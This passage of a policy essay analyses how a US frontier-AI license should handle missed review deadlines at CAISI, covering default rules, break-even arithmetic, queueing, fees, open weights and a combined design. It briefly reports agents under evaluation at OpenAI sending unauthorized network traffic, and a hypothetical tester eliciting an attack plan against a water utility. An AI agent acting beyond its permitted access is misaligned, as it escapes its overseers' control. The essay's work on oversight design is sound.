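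OpenAI seems to recognize the hiring problem. It wants CAISI to have the flexible pay and recruitment rules that Congress gave the semiconductor subsidy program, along with access to classified computers. It would pay for all of this with appropriations and proposes no fee on developers. The closest thing to a user fee is Anthropic's idea of a common industry fund for evaluators. As with the FDA's pool, no company would be buying its own review. The accounts of the three bills mention no fee.

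These companies could easily afford a fee. If five developers split the $100 million, each would pay $20 million a year. The July FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "very large" only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so the fee would be at most 0.6% of its average annual spending. At the lower threshold in Anthropic's framework, which can include a company that spends $1 billion a year on research, it would be up to 2%. A flat fee would burden the newest entrants most. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, in which the cost of audits and evaluations could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup about to reach the frontier.

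The choice of default also affects who will ask Congress to fund CAISI. Drug companies agreed to fees in 1992 because slow reviews were keeping their products off the market. Under the MONITOR Act, AI developers would be in the same position and would probably lobby for a bigger and faster CAISI. Under OpenAI's blueprint, an underfunded CAISI would do them little harm, because they could release on the deadline even if testing was unfinished. The public would have reason to complain, but most people would not know that the review had run out of time.

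## Which rules would suit a frontier model license

Suppose Congress creates a license along the lines of the MONITOR Act. A developer needs CAISI's approval before it releases a frontier model, and CAISI has 30 days to decide. The drafters still have to decide what happens if CAISI misses that deadline. Legislatures have already tried most of the options in other fields.

| Law | If the reviewer is late | Who bears most of the cost | How people get around the date |
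|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs, 1938 to 1962 | The company may sell the drug | Patients | Reviewers sent letters that restarted the clock |
| US drugs since 1992 | The company waits | The company and its patients | Reviewers can turn a drug down for now |
| Water certification | The state loses its say | People and wildlife downstream | Applicants resubmit; states deny in time |
| EU mergers | The merger may go ahead | Customers | The Commission pauses the clock; long talks come before filing |
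| US patents | The patent lasts longer | Later customers and competitors | Applicants use all the time they have for replies |
| New chemicals since 2016 | The company waits and may get its fee back | The company | The EPA gets the company to suspend the clock |
| Texas building plans | The applicant may use an outside reviewer | The applicant, who normally pays | Applicants can pick a friendly reviewer |

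In the three laws that favor the applicant when the agency misses its deadline (the 1938 drug act, water certification and EU mergers), officials found ways to stop or restart the count of days. The EPA did the same once a late review could cost it money. The patent office has had less reason to, because future customers pay for its delays, and it has continued to run late. Officials seem to try harder to get around a deadline when missing it would hurt them more. Drafters who choose a harsh consequence for CAISI should therefore put at least as much effort into the rules for counting days as into the consequence itself.

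### Three ways to miss June 30

Suppose a developer submits a model on June 1, so the decision is due by June 30. The decision could be late for quite different reasons.

- CAISI is overloaded. Its test crews are busy with other models until June 16 and will need until the middle of July.
- The developer withholds access. It hands over the public version on June 1 but keeps back the version without safeguards until June 21. Testers need that version to find out what the model could do for somebody who got past the safeguards.
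- A new danger turns up. On June 28, day 28, a tester gets the model to lay out an attack on a water utility's control system. Finding out whether the attack would work will take another two weeks.

| Rule | CAISI is overloaded | The developer withheld access | Danger found on day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | Developer and customers pay for the backlog | Developer pays for its own delay | Public stays protected, with no end date |
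| Automatic approval | Public bears the risk | Developer gains, after ten days of full testing | CAISI must refuse on two days' evidence or let the model out |
| Automatic approval, but the clock stops while the developer owes something | Public bears the risk, unless CAISI thinks of another question | Developer pays for its own delay | CAISI has no ground for a pause, since the developer owes nothing |
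| Wait, with cash for late days | Taxpayers pay | Nobody should pay, if the records are good | Taxpayers may pay for holding back a dangerous model |
| Fees for more reviewers | Rare; developers pay in advance | No help | A larger staff might get the answer sooner |
| Limited release on day 31 | Developer and public share the cost | Developer gains, unless the clock stops | Some customers get a model that may be dangerous |

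No rule in the table works well for all three delays. Requiring approval deals with withheld access and late discovery, but makes the developer wait out a backlog it did not cause. Automatic approval is tolerable for a backlog if the model is harmless, but bad for the other two delays. A backlog and withheld access both leave testing unfinished on July 1, so a rule that treats them differently can be applied only with a record of the review.

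A problem found on day 28 is the hardest case because neither side has done anything wrong. The tester found it late because it was hard to find, and the developer may not have known it was there. If the clock pauses only for the developer's failures, CAISI has to either refuse the model on a suspicion or invent a failure.

Officials can gain from stalling when the developer has to wait for approval, developers can gain from it when approval is automatic, and third parties can gain too. A competitor whose model is already on sale could easily lengthen a wait for approval by sending CAISI an alarming report in the fourth week. Researchers at Amazon supplied the report that led to the recall of Claude Fable 5. There is no sign that they meant to hurt a competitor, but an open-ended pause would give people who do a reason to send such reports. With a limited release, the first customers gain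 a little because they have the model before their own competitors do.

### When waiting is worth it

Whether to hold a model past its date depends on what the remaining days of testing are likely to achieve. Say the review needs *d* more days and each day of waiting costs society *c*. Let *H* be the size of the harm that the model might do, and *p* the chance that finishing the review would avert it. Waiting costs *c* × *d* and saves *p* × *H* on average, so it is worth it when

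*p* > (*c* × *d*) / *H*.

The figures below are illustrative and assume that each day of delay costs $20 million.

| Harm the review might avert | Break-even chance, 7 more days | Break-even chance, 30 more days |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 14% | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1.4% | 6% |
| $100 billion | 0.14% | 0.6% |

A 30-day wait costs $600 million. That is worth paying if the review has even a 1% chance of averting a $100 billion disaster, but not if the worst case is a $1 billion loss and the danger is merely possible. This comparison requires putting a dollar value on deaths. US agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules, so 10,000 deaths would count as over $100 billion.

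The probability *p* is lower than the chance that the model is dangerous, because the remaining tests must also catch the problem and the developer must fix it before anybody exploits it. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, the tests have a 40% chance of catching the problem, and the developer then has a 50% chance of fixing it in time. Multiplying the three gives 1%, which is high enough to justify a 30-day wait for a $100 billion harm but not for a $10 billion one.

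The daily cost is also easy to overstate, especially for developers, whose lost sales are mostly a private loss. Some customers buy from a rival in the meantime, and others buy the same thing a month later. If three-quarters of the $20 million is private, the cost to society is $5 million a day and the 30-day threshold for a $100 billion harm falls to 0.15%. *H* should likewise count only the harm the model adds. When weaker models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found with the technique that brought down Fable 5, *H* may be close to zero.

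Even an honest developer would do this sum differently. In *Certified Safe*, a detailed proposal for licensing frontier AI, Salvador (2024) doubts that liability would make developers bear the full cost of a disaster, since negligence would be hard to prove and the damages could bankrupt the company. If a developer expects to pay for only a fifth of a $100 billion harm, its break-even chance rises from 0.6% to 3%. Between those figures, the developer would release the model even though everybody else would be better off if it waited. That gap is a good reason to have a reviewer and not to let the release date depend on the developer's own estimate.

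*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game model in which a lab commits to a waiting period before release. The best period gets shorter, in steps, as delay becomes more expensive, and longer as the jump in capability grows. The paper also estimates that the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview added more to attack than to defense. A uniform 30-day period is therefore crude. A modest successor might warrant ten days, and a model that does something no earlier model has done, 60.

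*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open-weight systems, whose underlying files anyone can download. It subtracts a yearly cost of delay from the benefits, but also counts harm that builds up before release. The simple threshold omits that harm, and withholding another model does not reduce it if it comes from models already in circulation.

Nobody will know *p* to within a factor of two, and probably not within a factor of ten, but the rule still helps in deciding what a license should cover. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, current state bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. At that lower limit, a month's wait on these numbers would need a 60% chance of success to be justified. A license that delays releases makes more sense for dangers ten or a hundred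 times larger, with liability and reporting rules for the rest.

### Why reviewers need idle time

The cheapest way to deal with late reviews is to make them rare, which requires reviewers to have spare time. A simple queueing model shows how much they need.

Suppose CAISI can finish an average of four models a month, and that developers submit them at random times. Some reviews are quick and others slow. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

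1 / (4 − arrivals) months,

where arrivals are the models submitted per month. The same model also gives the share of reviews that take longer than a month.

| Models submitted per month | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average time to a decision | Reviews that take over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 43% | 0.4 months | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 1 month | 37% |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2.5 months | 67% |
| 3.9 | 98% | 10 months | 90% |

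Increasing the work by 20%, from 3 models a month to 3.6, makes the average wait two and a half times as long. The reviewers could still finish everything if models arrived evenly, but models come in bursts, and reviewers can't use the idle time in a quiet week to review models that arrive later.

The FDA aims to answer 90% of applications within its time limits, which are longer than a month. To answer 90% within a month, this office would have to be idle more than half the time, which a budget committee would see as waste. But suppose the office handles 3.6 models a month and Congress pays for enough staff to finish five instead of four. The average wait would fall from 2.5 months to about 0.7, or by about 54 days. If each of those days delayed a release and cost $20 million, the extra staff would save about $1 billion per model. The true saving would be much smaller, because developers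 could submit earlier and some of the wait would overlap with their own work, but even a fiftieth of that would easily pay for the staff.

CAISI's queues could be longer than the formula predicts because developers tend to launch at the same time. They could also be shorter, because developers know their launch plans months ahead and could book test weeks. With about five companies involved, an official could manage the bookings in a spreadsheet, as long as each company's planned dates were kept secret from the others.

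CAISI has no spare time. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) called it tiny and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Jake Taylor, who set up the center, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind what they can do. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he proposes public, standardized testing tools. These would help with the queue because a developer could run the standard tests before June 1 and fix any problems they found, leaving the review crews to look for what the tools miss.

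Hiring would be the other difficulty. Salvador reports that only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government, and that the aviation regulator employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts to certify aircraft. He still thinks an AI regulator could manage with fewer, because frontier models cost so much to train that few would be under review at once. This was a fair guess in 2024, but it depends on how many models the law covers. He notes that a fixed computing-power threshold would catch more companies every year as training got cheaper, and cites a study that has the cost of reaching the threshold falling from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028.

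*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a similar worry that Britain's AI Security Institute could be overwhelmed if frontier capabilities spread to more developers. Congress would need to let the regulator raise its threshold without new legislation, or the review queue would grow no matter how many people the regulator hired.

### How AI differs from drugs, dams and patents

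The most obvious difference is that a frontier model goes out of date much sooner than a drug. Salvador writes that no company's lead in frontier AI lasts more than a year. A 30-day delay takes away less than 1% of the sales of a drug with 12 years of protection, but about a sixth of the sales of a model replaced after six months. A drafter therefore can't simply copy the FDA's three-month extension, which would take up half of that model's commercial life. A slow review also loses its value to the public. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Can Say No?* that inspecting a system after a newer one has replaced it gives "formal governance without effective control".

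Developers also change models after release, which drugmakers rarely do with a molecule. If five developers each sent an update every month to CAISI, which can finish four reviews a month, the queue would keep growing. Thresholds for which updates need re-evaluation, like those in OpenAI's plan, therefore seem unavoidable. Each update should be compared with the last version CAISI fully reviewed. Otherwise a developer could, even unintentionally, avoid review of a large change by making it in a dozen small updates.

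Patent law compensates for delay with extra time, but a frontier model license has no obvious equivalent, because a developer has no exclusive right to sell a certain kind of AI model and so has no right to extend. Paying cash would lead to the same dispute about value as it would for patents, and nobody would have sold the product yet. Moving a delayed developer to the front of the next queue would cost the government nothing, but it would make another developer late, as the FDA's priority vouchers can.

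Because there are few frontier developers, reviews are easier to schedule but favoritism is more tempting. If five companies compete, delaying one company's review by a month helps the other four, and everyone in the industry can estimate by how much. A published record of each review's dates and pauses would matter more for frontier models than for patents, where one late file among hundreds of thousands changes very little.

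Companies also use their models internally before they sell them. A late review therefore hurts them less, since a developer still waiting on day 31 can use its best model to write code. But internal use also makes a review at release too late to address some of the danger. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized network traffic from agents under evaluation in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A release deadline would not have applied to those agents, because OpenAI was still testing them.

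Some proposals would therefore start the review much earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies notify the government before large training runs, later submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need approval to begin. Under Salvador's scheme, the regulator would authorize training and, while it was under way, agree with the developer on a list of requirements and the experiments to meet them. Most disputes about what counts as a complete application would then be settled before training ended.

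Some modeling evidence favors doing the work early. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compared rules for pacing AI under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. Rules that moved computing power into safety research early reduced risk most consistently, and one kind cut the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. Rules that delayed development late did not help consistently, though they did help if safety research became more productive as models improved or if the danger lasted beyond the period of fastest progress. The paper is about the pace of development, not licensing queues, so it supports early review only by analogy, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumptions.

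#### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone in June 2026 because it controlled the computers the model ran on. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numerical files that make it work, can't do this, because people will copy the files within hours and no later order will reach all the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that once the weights are public, there is no company where a supervisor could be based.

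Under the break-even rule, a delay is easier to justify for released weights than for a hosted model, which customers reach through the developer's own servers. Suppose a model could eventually do $100 billion of harm. If it is hosted, the developer might notice the misuse and shut it down after a tenth of that harm. Releasing the hosted version then risks $10 billion, and a 30-day wait is worth it if the chance of averting that harm is above 6%. Releasing the weights risks the full $100 billion, so the threshold is 0.6%. If the real chance were 2%, the right decision on day 31 would be to release the hosted version and hold the weights.

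A license shouldn't have a single default for late reviews. If CAISI hasn't responded by the deadline, release might reasonably go ahead when the developer can withdraw the model, but publishing weights should require explicit approval. The White House framework of August 2026, by contrast, covers only closed models. That may be practical if the most capable models are mostly closed, but it leaves out the releases that are hardest to undo.

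Hosting is an imperfect safeguard because someone could get what they need for a weapon on the first afternoon, and shutting the model down on day 40 would not undo that. For dangers of this kind, a hosted release is nearly as hard to reverse as an open one, so testers should look for them first.

### A combined rule

No single option deals with all three delays, so a sensible license would combine several, as in the example design below. The exact numbers matter less than how the parts fit together.

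**The review period would start when testers have full access.** CAISI would publish a checklist of what testers need, such as a version of the model without safeguards, enough computing power and a named engineer to answer questions. The developer would declare when it had provided everything on the list, and CAISI would have three working days to name anything missing. If it named nothing, the review period would count from the day of the declaration. CAISI would have to decide and publish what it needs in advance, which the government hasn't managed so far. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration's framework was still unpublished.

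Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep the clocks, because "the party being measured can move both numbers". In a licensing review, that concern applies to CAISI as much as to the developer, since CAISI's own lateness would be measured too. AI testing leaves better records than drug testing does, because the developer's servers can automatically log when the testers' account worked and how much they used it. Giving both sides the log every day would prevent most disputes about who was waiting for whom. Falsifying it should carry a heavy fine, perhaps one tied to worldwide revenue. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic has suggested such fines for other violations.

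**CAISI could stop the clock once per model, for up to 14 days.** A named official would have to write down a specific danger and the test that would show whether the model poses it. A backlog or a general need for more time wouldn't qualify. At $20 million a day, the pause would cost at most $280 million, so it would be worth it if it had at least about a 0.3% chance of preventing a $100 billion harm. An official outside the test team would hear any objection within three days. Separately, time when the log shows the developer had cut off access wouldn't count toward the deadline.

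The First Amendment may require a licensing agency to decide promptly. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether a licensing scheme for AI models would survive a free-speech challenge. They think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that the courts haven't settled the matter. If a court did treat a license as a restraint on speech, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. A scheme that judges considered neutral about content could survive with fewer of these safeguards. A rule that let the agency delay its decision indefinitely would be the part most likely to fail.

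**A missed date leads to a limited release.** If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could offer a hosted version to customers whose identity it had verified, with all safeguards on and logs kept. After 30 more days without a decision, it could offer the hosted version to everyone. It couldn't publish the weights until CAISI approved them. The developer would choose the first customers by published criteria, so that officials wouldn't decide which companies got access, as many suspected they did with GPT-5.6.

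This default is only safe if CAISI can order a hosted model switched off quickly, and legislators have been wary of that power. According to CSIS, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely was among the most controversial parts of a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. A federal license that releases models by default would need to include that requirement, at least for models still waiting for a review. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, and a fast right of appeal.

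**Developers pay a standing fee.** Each large developer would pay an annual fee in proportion to its spending on AI, whether or not it submitted anything and whatever CAISI decided. A charge per review would discourage developers from submitting early versions and leave CAISI short of money in quiet months, when it ought to be building tools. Congress should also set a minimum for public funding that rises with the number of reviews, not just with inflation as in the drug program.

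**Refunds come from outside CAISI's budget.** If CAISI had $5 million to spend on each review, the Commerce Department could pay $250,000 from its general funds for each day a review ran late, for up to 20 days. That would put the penalty on the officials who decide CAISI's staffing, though it wouldn't compensate a developer that was losing $20 million a day.

**Outside reviewers take the overflow.** By day five, CAISI would have to say whether it had a team available. If it didn't, it would assign the review to a randomly chosen organization that it had already vetted. The common pool would pay for the work, and CAISI would still make the final decision. It is debatable whether outsiders should do more. Khan's review for the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with only about five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private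 industry built from scratch. CSIS found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the New York and California bills before the governors signed them, while Illinois kept it. Using outsiders only for overflow would require fewer of them and would probably meet less resistance.

#### The same three delays again

If CAISI is overloaded, it becomes clear by June 5 instead of June 30 that no review team is available, and an outside reviewer starts within days. If that reviewer is also late, verified customers get the hosted model on July 1 and the department starts losing money. The developer loses some sales, the public takes a small and reversible risk, and the officials who control the budget have a reason to hire more reviewers.

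If a developer withholds the version without safeguards until June 21, the 30 days for review start that day and the decision is due by July 20. The developer loses 20 days of sales through its own choice. That loss makes a fine unnecessary, and no official has to prove a motive. The developer also can't get a limited release on July 1, because the decision isn't due yet.

When the danger is found on June 28, CAISI describes the suspected attack in writing and stops the clock. The tests can run until July 12, and the decision is due two or three days after that. If the attack works, CAISI refuses the model or approves it with a fix. If the tests are inconclusive, an official has to decide on the available evidence and sign the decision, which the developer can appeal. The developer bears the cost of these two weeks, which is somewhat unfair if the alarm is false. But the developer is best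 placed to prevent such alarms by testing earlier, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should compensate it for building something that looked dangerous.

CAISI could still abuse the pause by claiming a vague danger on day 28 of every review. Requiring a specific test makes this harder, and so would publishing a count of the pauses. If CAISI had paused 18 of its last 20 reviews in the final week, Congress and the press could conclude that it was abusing the pause.

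### Objections

Developers will say, correctly, that any compulsory wait helps foreign competitors who don't have one. How much developers lose depends on the limits. Under the combined rule, a hosted model with a complete file gets a decision or a limited release after 30 days, or about 45 with a pause. GPT-5.6 took about six weeks from the first government previews to its public launch, with no written limit. The worst ordinary case would therefore be about as long as OpenAI's wait in 2026, and OpenAI would have known the latest date from the start. Developers would still be worse off than with no review, so one that expects the government never to interfere with a launch again would be right to prefer the old arrangement. After the summer of 2026, that seems unlikely.

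They may also object to handing over a version of the model without safeguards, since a leak from a government lab would be worse than a leak from the company. Testing the model inside the developer's own secure systems largely addresses this concern and would also produce the access log.

Safety advocates have a stronger objection, which is that a missed deadline is no evidence of whether a model is safe. A Congress that wanted fewer restrictions could cut CAISI's budget, wait, and get releases by default without voting for them. Standing fees make this harder but don't prevent it, because Congress also controls whether CAISI may spend the fees. One answer is to suspend default release whenever public funding falls below the minimum. Developers would then have to wait for approval, which would give them a strong reason to lobby for the funding. This would penalize them for a decision they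 didn't make, but they can get Congress's attention much more easily than the public can.

Advocates will add that 30 days isn't long enough to understand a new model, and they are probably right, though 90 days probably isn't either. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the time needed to check a model, which is limited because reviewers define the tests beforehand, from the time needed to understand it, which may have no limit. A license can set a deadline only for checking. CAISI could add the remaining questions, which they call review debt, to the checklist for the developer's next model, so that a company couldn't keep releasing models with the same question unanswered.

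People who think the next model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that civilization couldn't recover from will not accept any rule that releases a model by default when its review runs late. Given that estimate, they are right, because no plausible harm from delay would outweigh the risk. The combined rule suits dangers that are large but that a recall could limit. If testers seriously suspect that a model could cause an unrecoverable disaster, CAISI should refuse it outright and give its reasons.

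Small firms worry that a license would protect the companies that can afford it. When Dario Amodei called in June for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. Salvador gives the worry some support, noting that regulators elsewhere tend to approve products from larger and older producers faster and on less evidence. He considers the problem easy to fix, because few small firms would be training models this large and the fees could subsidize those that did. A fee in proportion to spending, free help with the checklist and a threshold that rises over time would solve most of the problem.

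A subsidy would not remove all of the unfairness to small developers. A new company often competes by publishing its weights because it can't afford the computers to host a popular model or the sales staff to find customers. Under the combined rule, a large developer with a late review can sell the hosted version on day 31, while a small one that publishes weights must wait for CAISI's approval. CAISI could reduce the unfairness by reviewing small developers' open-weight models first, and there would be so few of these at the frontier that other reviews would barely be delayed. The remaining difference exists because nobody can recall published weights, and a subsidy can't change that.
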